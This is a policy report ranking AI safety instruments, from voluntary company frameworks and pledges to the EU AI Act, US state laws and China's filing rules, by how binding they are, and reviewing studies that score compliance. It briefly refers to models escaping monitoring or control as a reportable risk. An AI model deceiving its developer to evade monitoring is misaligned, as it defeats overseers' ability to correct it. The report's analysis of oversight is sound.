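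Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI appear on both lists of signatories. Google, Meta and xAI, which had all signed at Seoul, appear on neither. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that neither China nor the United States had signed, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussions. A pledge cannot constrain companies that never made it, which here include some of the signatories' main competitors.

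Developers that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promised to set up ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which the White House pledge of 2023 did not cover. Other terms are looser. The companies will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that currently allows little outside testing can continue as before. All the signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This promise has no effect in countries without such standards, and the law may already require compliance in countries that have them.

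The Paris Call sets no deadlines. Stanciuc also noted that it has no shared risk limits, and reported that the French safety group CeSIA considered the declaration too weak. Without deadlines or limits, even a sympathetic government would struggle to tell when a company had broken its promise. The declaration could still help outsiders compare developers' test results if the signatories carry out the plans for common evaluation methods and a public store of results.

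The Dumfries House Principles, a newer pledge, are harder to place on the scale. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the ten principles. King Charles had invited the parties to a meeting in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted the text. The king's invitation gives the principles some official prestige, but a pledge drafted by a nonprofit is closer to level 1 than one negotiated with ministers would be.

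### Testing by government institutes

At level 3, officials can examine a model for themselves. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on risks. The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023, also tests developers' models before release by agreement. Both bodies negotiate their access with developers, and neither can demand a model or block its release.

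Companies have reasons to agree to voluntary testing by government institutes. Government testers may know more than a company's own staff about nuclear weapons or foreign hackers, partly from secret information, and the company can tell customers that an official body has examined its model. In return, the company gives up some time and confidentiality. If the institute finds a serious problem, the company decides what to do about it, but ignoring the problem is riskier once officials know about it.

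### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) extended voluntary testing to the intelligence agencies. It told federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to design a voluntary framework with developers, both within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government networks, would use the benchmark to decide which models were "covered frontier models".

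Under that framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Some summaries, including King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, describe the 30 days as preceding public release, but in the order they precede the release to partners, which may come earlier. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered access for a single day would still be within the terms.

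An earlier draft of the order proposed a 90-day access period. According to The Washington Times (2026), companies reportedly feared that this could delay their products or stop them sharing models with allied countries that do their own testing. The newspaper noted that the opposition had been attributed to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks, while OpenAI reportedly supported the order. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May, telling reporters he did not want to hinder America's lead over China. The companies' opposition suggests they thought even a voluntary request could hurt their business, since a company that felt free to refuse would have had little reason to fight over the length of the access period.

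The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. The White House added on social media that it was not overseeing AI models and called such oversight government overreach. The order's clause limits only what officials can do under that section, so they keep their powers under other laws, including the export control powers that the government used against Anthropic ten days later.

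Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House gave CBS News no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmark and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Classifying the benchmark makes sense, because a public test of hacking ability could help attackers and let developers train their models to the test. That reason does not apply to the framework's ordinary terms, such as what a company agrees to do after a bad result. Unless those terms are published, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has kept to them.

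The tests are also narrow. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that they assess hacking and that companies can decline them. The tests would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) observed that the arrangement could provide a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, and advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30-day testing period. If developers follow that advice, the order will have changed their plans without imposing a legal duty. But a company that builds the testing period into its schedule from the start may lose no time.

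### How general law can attach to a promise

A company can face legal sanctions for breaking a voluntary promise if it used the promise to sell something. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general enforce similar laws. The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

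Privacy policies show how a government can enforce a voluntary promise. No general federal law dictated what most American companies' privacy policies should promise, but the FTC could sue a company that broke its published promises. Facebook settled such a case in 2011 by accepting an order about how it handled users' data. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated that order. The 2011 settlement included no fine, and the later penalty depended on the order it had put in place.

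If an AI developer tells business customers that it blocks requests for help with biological weapons, then secretly switches off the filter, a regulator could argue that it deceived them. The case would be much weaker if the company had first amended its framework and announced the change, since customers who signed up afterwards would have known what they were getting. Deception law can therefore punish a company for secretly departing from its policy, but it offers little recourse against one that weakens the policy openly. The regulator would also have to prove that the promise mattered to customers, which is harder for a safeguard against a distant catastrophe than for one that protects their own data.

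Securities law protects investors in a similar way. Its general ban on fraud covers even private sales of shares, but a plaintiff suing under it must show that the company intended to mislead or was reckless. When a company registers shares for sale to the public, people who buy them can sue over a materially false statement in the registration documents without proving any intent to deceive. An AI developer that described a safety test in those documents as routine, when it had stopped running the test, could owe its shareholders money even if the error was merely careless. Such a claim would compensate investors for their losses, but not people the model had harmed.

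Regulators have used securities law against misleading statements about safety. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX after fatal crashes. Courts are less receptive when a company has only expressed an aspiration. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Hewlett-Packard shareholders that the company's ethics code had misled them because its chief executive had broken it. The judges considered such codes inherently aspirational. A developer would probably defend its safety framework as aspirational too.

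No frontier developer appears to have been penalised under consumer or securities law for breaking a safety framework or a pledge to a government. The nearest cases concern claims about particular products. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI software to hospitals, over allegedly misleading claims about how rarely the software made things up. That year the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for overstating their use of AI. State attorneys general have sued chatbot companies for allegedly presenting their products as safe for children, but these suits concern what the companies told users rather than what they promised in a framework.

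This kind of liability could make companies' promises vaguer. Anthropic describes the targets in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and a court would struggle to treat missing a goal as lying. The same policy commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, which is specific enough for anyone to check. General law is therefore easier to apply to promises about paperwork than to promises about how safe a model will be.

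## Placing the EU code and the frontier AI statutes on the scale

A company that breaks a promise at levels 1 to 3 faces no fine for the breach itself. The EU AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois carry fines, but all four leave companies to write many of the safety rules. The EU's duties and California's SB 53 already apply. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois begin a year later, so any effect of those two laws by December 2026 could only have come from companies preparing for them.

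### What Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market. These companies, called providers, must all keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less computation.

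The lower threshold covers many more models. Estimates from May 2026 put three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen more above 10^25. They are cited in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, international and company schemes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Both counts are probably too low, because developers seldom disclose how much computing they used. None of the three models above 10^26 was Anthropic's, but Anthropic has published a framework to comply with the California law.

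Article 55 sets out the extra duties. A provider must evaluate its model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. The text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 55*, does not specify how many tests are enough or what level of security is adequate.

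The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the duty to report incidents depends on a single definition whose scope is unclear. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and the institute suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. The Commission would struggle to fine a company for not reporting an incident that may not have been reportable.

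### What signing the code changes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the AI Office published the final version on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025)). According to the European Commission, the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

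A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a framework much like the ones at level 1 and to give the AI Office a copy. It must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and large-scale manipulation of people. The company chooses its own risk tiers, decides how much risk is acceptable, and promises to go ahead with a model only if the risk is within that limit. It also sends the AI Office a report on each new model, normally by its release. The AI Office does not have to approve either document before the model goes on sale.

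The code is stricter about outside checks. Signatories must use independent evaluators unless their model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The first exception leaves plenty of room for argument about what counts as similar. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, which CSIS lists as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

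Most of the best-known Western developers signed the whole code in 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published that August.

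Meta's refusal to sign the code did not release it from Article 55. Suppose two companies each release a model above the EU threshold, and only one has signed the code. Both must evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The signatory can show that it followed the code, for example by hiring outside evaluators. The other company may use its own staff, but under Article 55 it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". If its tests are poor, it has broken the Act. If the signatory stops hiring outside evaluators, it has not automatically broken the Act, but it can no longer rely on the code and must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

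Signing the code offers less protection than meeting a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that meets such a standard is legally presumed to have complied, while one that follows the code may only "rely on" it as evidence. Under the Act, the code is a stopgap until a standard appears.

The other benefits of signing depend on how the Commission uses its discretion. In guidelines from July 2025, it said it would focus its supervision of signatories on whether they kept to the code, while non-signatories might receive more requests for information. It also suggested that non-signatories compare their measures with the code's. The code is therefore a level 4 instrument that affects even a company that rejected it, because officials will judge the company's measures against it.

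### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching Article 55. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. These powers allow officials to start by asking questions and go as far as taking a model off the market.

Under *Article 91*, the Commission can require a provider to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If documents are not enough, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The Commission can ask for access through an API, which lets other software query the model, or by other technical means, including source code (Blue Note Logic's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*). Companies that build products on someone else's model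 may notice problems that officials would miss, and they can complain about suspected breaches through a procedure the Commission described in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

Article 93 contains the strongest powers. The Commission may request that a provider take steps to comply, that it reduce a risk, or that it "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission may request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but a request for withdrawal only has to be necessary and appropriate.

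A provider that ignores a request from the Commission can be fined. *Article 101* sets the ceiling at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to infringing the rules, withholding information and refusing access to a model. The €15 million limit is the higher of the two for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15 per cent of it, while the largest developers could be fined no more than 3 per cent. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must give it a hearing. It must also take account of any commitments the provider made under the code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

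These powers reach level 6, though less firmly than a licensing system would. Providers don't have to wait for approval before releasing a model. The sanction for ignoring a withdrawal request is a fine, so a company that expected the model to earn more than the fine might choose to pay it. But few companies are likely to risk openly defying the regulator of one of their largest markets.

Article 93 also has a gentler procedure for providers that offer, during talks with the AI Office, to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it sees no grounds for further action. This procedure comes closer than any of the American state laws to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, in which officials must accept a company's rules before those rules become binding.

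### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In AGORA's copy of the statute, the framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights, the risks from models that the company uses only internally, and the use of outside evaluators. A company that used no outside evaluators could perhaps comply by saying so in its framework. Singer and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements the law.

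The duty to publish transparency reports is easier to check because anyone can see whether a report has appeared. Every frontier developer must publish one by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The company may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must explain why and keep the redacted text for five years.

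The duty to report critical safety incidents is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public will not see the reports. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce an anonymised summary of them each year.

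Employees may be a better source of evidence. A developer may not silence or punish staff who work on these risks for telling the attorney general about a violation or a catastrophic danger. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

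The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the clause sets no penalty for failing to do so. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a departure from the company's own framework. The act gives no official the power to delay or withdraw a model. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

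### New York and Illinois

New York began with a stricter law, the original RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought most of the text into line with California's and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The final text has no whistleblower protections. It also omits an earlier condition, still listed in some summaries, that a model's computing must have cost more than $100 million.

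The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still goes further than California on supervision. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and charges large developers for the office's running costs. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The office can also write rules and consider extra reporting requirements, so it could tighten the regime without new legislation.

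New York's disclosure requirement creates a register of companies, which belongs at level 5. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the act gives the office no power to reject it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The register could still make a licensing system easier to set up later, because officials would already know which companies to include.

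Illinois has a similar filing rule, which takes effect with its whistleblower protections on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The framework and audit duties follow on 1 January 2028. California added a similar outside-audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York dropped its version after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according to NYU Stern. Technology companies also lobbied fiercely against the Illinois proposal, although Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part.

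The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes rules intended to keep auditors independent. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish it and send it to the attorney general, but may redact sensitive material from both versions. The auditor may therefore see evidence of a breach that is hidden from the attorney general, the only official who can sue. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

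Higher penalties for repeat violations make some difference. In the earlier example of a $10 million safety requirement, California would have to prove eleven violations before the fines exceeded the cost of complying. New York or Illinois would need to prove five, if a court counted each violation separately.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set, with California contributing transparency, New York contributing an oversight office and Illinois contributing an audit. It argues that together they move American regulation closer to the EU's. They do so for the documents companies must produce, but much less for enforcement, since the state laws give officials no power to evaluate a model or order its withdrawal, and their fines do not rise with a company's revenue.

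The state laws may also be less durable. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Trump administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers burdensome. All three states have planned for a milder outcome in which federal rules replace some of their own. California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. Illinois will accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but only if the substitute requires independent audits.

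### How a company's own document becomes binding

All three state laws impose a publish-and-follow duty, which gives legal force to promises a company wrote for itself. For example, a developer's framework might commit it to having outside biologists test each new model before release. In 2025 the company could have skipped the test to release a model sooner, and it would have risked little more than criticism. If the same sentence is in the framework it publishes under SB 53, skipping the test is a violation, so the promise moves from level 1 to level 5. The attorney general has to prove only that the company did not do what it promised in its framework, not that the model was dangerous or that anyone suffered harm.

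The company must follow its framework, but it can change it. It could delete the sentence about biologists, release the model, and publish the new text with a justification up to 30 days later. A prosecutor might argue that the published version binds the company until a new one replaces it, and the statute does not settle the point. If the company publishes the change before the release, the prosecutor has little basis for that argument. The duty is therefore more useful against a company that breaks its promises secretly or in a rush than against one that plans ahead. As with consumer and securities law, the threat of a penalty also gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises, and the statute sets no minimum standard that would prevent this.

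### Separate documents for compliance

Some developers have written a separate framework for legal compliance while keeping their existing one for their own use. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. In May 2026, OpenAI similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework.

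A company can have legitimate reasons to split its commitments between a compliance framework and a separate policy. It may want to try an ambitious safeguard that it is not sure it can sustain, and would hesitate if falling short could lead to a lawsuit. But the split also lets a company put its strongest promises in the document that prosecutors will find harder to enforce. For example, Anthropic's promise to delay a model under certain conditions is in its Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic broke that promise, California would have its easiest case if the compliance framework also contained it.

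SB 53 may still apply to the voluntary documents, because it defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A voluntary safety policy fits that description whatever its title, so the attorney general could argue that the company must comply with the policy as well as the framework it designated under the law. The company would reply that it had designated only the framework. No court appears to have decided the question.

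Prosecutors could also use the ban on misleading statements, which covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, not just what it says in its compliance framework. A company that claimed to be following its voluntary policy while ignoring it could be penalized for the claim, unless it had made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Like consumer law, the ban would apply to a company that lied about its policy but not to one that openly weakened it.

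Comparing a company's voluntary policy with its compliance framework can also help show which promises it is willing to be legally bound by. If the policy contains a promise that the framework omits, the company may have been unwilling to make that promise under threat of a fine. The omission does not prove this, because the law may not require anything on that subject.

### South Korea and China

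South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its main safety duties apply to models above a computing threshold of 10^26 operations, set by decree. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life, maintain a system for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. This power is close to level 6, but the maximum fine for defying such an order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. A large developer that obeyed would probably do so to protect its standing with the ministry.

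China requires more before release, but mostly to prevent other dangers. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Filing works much like a licence in practice, because officials review the material and test the model before they accept it. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should prepare at least 500 questions that a model ought to refuse, and show that it refuses at least 95 per cent of a sample. The standard focuses on matters such as political content, discrimination and personal rights. The measures do not cover models that a company uses only internally, though safety frameworks increasingly do. China's filing system is therefore at level 6 for public services, but a model could pass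 without anyone testing whether it might escape its developer's control.

### All the instruments on one scale

The voluntary testing under the June 2026 executive order is the hardest American instrument to place. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a company faces no legally enforceable punishment for departing from it. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that the government turned the arrangement into "a licensing system in disguise" when it later used export controls against Anthropic, which said it had worked with officials on testing. The testing is still voluntary in law, so it belongs at level 3, but developers may now be more afraid to refuse. The export control directive belongs at level 6.

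| Instrument | Level | Who writes the rule? | Is it optional? | Who checks? | What is the sanction? | Can the state stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | 1 | The company | Yes | The company and reviewers it picks | Damage to reputation | No |
| Dumfries House Principles | Between 1 and 2 | A nonprofit | Yes | No regulator | Damage to reputation | No |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 2 | The White House and companies | Yes | Nobody in particular | Damage to reputation | No |
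| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 2 | Governments and companies | Yes | Mainly the company | Damage to reputation | No |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | 2 | The White House and companies | Yes | Auditors the companies hire | Damage to reputation | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 2 | Governments, companies and researchers | Yes | Independent evaluators, where appropriate | Damage to reputation | No |
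| Agreements with the US and British institutes | 3 | The institute and the company | Yes | The institute | Worse relations with the government | No |
| Testing under the June 2026 executive order | 3 | The president, agencies and developers | Yes | The NSA and other agencies | None in the order | Not under the order |
| EU code of practice | 4 | Independent experts | Yes, but the duties behind it are not | The AI Office | None of its own; fines for breaching Article 55 | Not through the code |
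| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 5 | EU legislators | No | The AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Through Article 93 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | 6 | The Commission | No | The AI Office | The same fines | Yes, by requesting withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | 5 | The legislature; the company writes its framework | No | The attorney general and the emergency office | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
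| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 5 | As in California | No | The attorney general and a new office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois act, from 2027 and 2028 | 5 | As in California | No | A yearly auditor, the attorney general and an emergency agency | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 5, with some level 6 powers | The legislature and the science ministry | No | The science ministry | Up to 30 million won for defying an order | It can order a company to stop a violation |
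| China's filing rules | 6 | The state | No, for covered public services | The Cyberspace Administration | Orders to correct or suspend the service | Yes, before or after release |

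## Studies that score companies against their commitments

Several research groups have checked whether companies keep their commitments, usually by splitting each commitment into small questions and searching public documents for answers. The scores are mostly low. On average, companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments had published evidence for about half of what the researchers looked for. It is much harder to tell from such scores whether the commitments changed companies' behavior.

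### From a promise to a score

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators. A company earned one point on an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described, and no points otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

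To protect model weights from theft by employees, companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program", on a par with the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues scored this promise as a single indicator worth one point, and each point made up 3.3 percentage points of a company's total. Anthropic earned the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider risk programme among its security measures. Amazon did not, because the researchers found no evidence specific to Nova, its main family of models. OpenAI didn't earn it either.

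Anthropic's evidence was a policy that the company wrote and checks itself, so a level 1 promise was part of the evidence that it had kept a level 2 promise. Nobody tested whether the programme was robust or would catch a thief. Amazon may have a company-wide programme that covers Nova without having said so publicly.

The mean score was 52 per cent in the published abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper and 53.3 per cent in the body. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The method can overrate a company as well as underrate it, because some points were easy to get. All 16 companies earned one for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and companies that made no audio or images got full marks for watermarking them, which supplied four of Anthropic's 24 points. Meta earned a point for protecting children through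 its work with child-safety groups, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### When silence counts as failure

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper is inconsistent about Palantir, which is among the 11 in the text but has full marks in one of the tables. If the table is right, the average is 22.9 per cent and ten companies scored zero. The discrepancy does not affect the scores of the leading developers, which were 67 per cent for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, 33 per cent for Google and zero for Meta.

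A zero here means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail, because the details could help thieves. Some of the eleven also develop few models of their own, so the promise had little to do with their business.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. They still think it fair to judge companies on public evidence, because the companies made the commitments publicly and have spoken in favour of transparency. One stated aim of the commitments was to earn public trust, which is difficult if the public cannot see what a company has done. They add that at least one company satisfied each indicator for weight security, so others could probably reveal more without helping an attacker.

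The researchers' argument is most convincing for public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish. Every company described what its main model could do, which also helps to sell it. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations that satisfied the researchers. The other eleven companies' silence is close to a broken promise, unless they had released no model powerful enough for the pledge to cover.

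### Why some signatories scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues found a wider gap between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and the other companies. Members averaged 74 per cent, and the others averaged 41 per cent.

The two comparisons are almost the same, because six of the seven July signatories were the forum's six members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but Inflection's score does not support the idea that signing early explains the difference in scores.

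Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes technical guidance on carrying out safety commitments. Amazon and Anthropic also each received two points for sharing information through the forum, but those points explain only a small part of the gap. The members were also among the largest and most advanced developers, with more staff to test models and write reports. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

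Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, so their results cannot show what the pledge achieved. That would require scores from before July 2023 and scores for similar companies that never signed. For example, if signatories had risen from 40 to 53 per cent while comparable non-signatories rose from 30 to 43, the signatories would still be ahead, but both groups would have gained 13 points and there would be no reason to credit the pledge with the improvement.

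### How demanding the frameworks are

A company can get a high score for keeping easy promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit SaferAI, instead examined how much companies had promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

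These percentages do not measure compliance, so Anthropic could follow every sentence of its framework and still score 34. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explained that in a similar SaferAI review in July 2025, 0 per cent meant a framework did not mention a principle and 100 per cent meant exemplary practice. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural when a young industry like frontier AI is compared with industries that have decades of experience.

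The study therefore added a standard taken from the AI industry itself. A company that matched the best score any of the twelve had achieved on each criterion would get 54 per cent overall, three times the median.

| Area of the framework | Median score | Score from matching the best of the twelve on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
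| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Companies can appoint a risk officer or an auditor without a scientific breakthrough, so technical difficulty cannot explain these scores. It might explain the lack of a reliable defence against a model escaping control, for which Stelling and colleagues found little beyond plans for research.

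Most frameworks also scored close to zero on identifying unknown risks. None reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would accept. Many used terms such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Under a duty to publish a framework and follow it, a company that has promised only to consider a pause can continue development without breaching that duty.

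### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a framework by February 2025 is unusually easy to audit. The Midas Project (2025) checked all sixteen original signatories that month and found that most, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

Some companies published late. By the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four more companies had joined the original sixteen, and twelve companies had published a policy, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not. Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, still had no published framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral may have written one privately, since the EU code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office but not to publish them in full. A private framework would not satisfy the Seoul pledge,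 but it would explain how a company could neglect that pledge while complying with a code backed by statute.

The Seoul record is better evidence that commitments constrain companies than most of the scores are, because some companies published frameworks for the first time. But European officials were also drafting a code that would require much the same document, and rivals had already published theirs, so the pledge was not the only influence on these companies.

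### The AI Safety Index

The evidence on Mistral and Z.ai comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers much more than frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment and whistleblowing. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+, on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five scored below 1, and three of them, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed.

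The institute also sent the nine companies a questionnaire, which five answered. A questionnaire can reveal conduct that a company's published documents omit. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. A requirement to test before public release would not prevent this, even though a model can also do harm inside a company. The institute could not verify the answers. It left out spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it, whereas Wang and colleagues had given zeros for similar nondisclosure.

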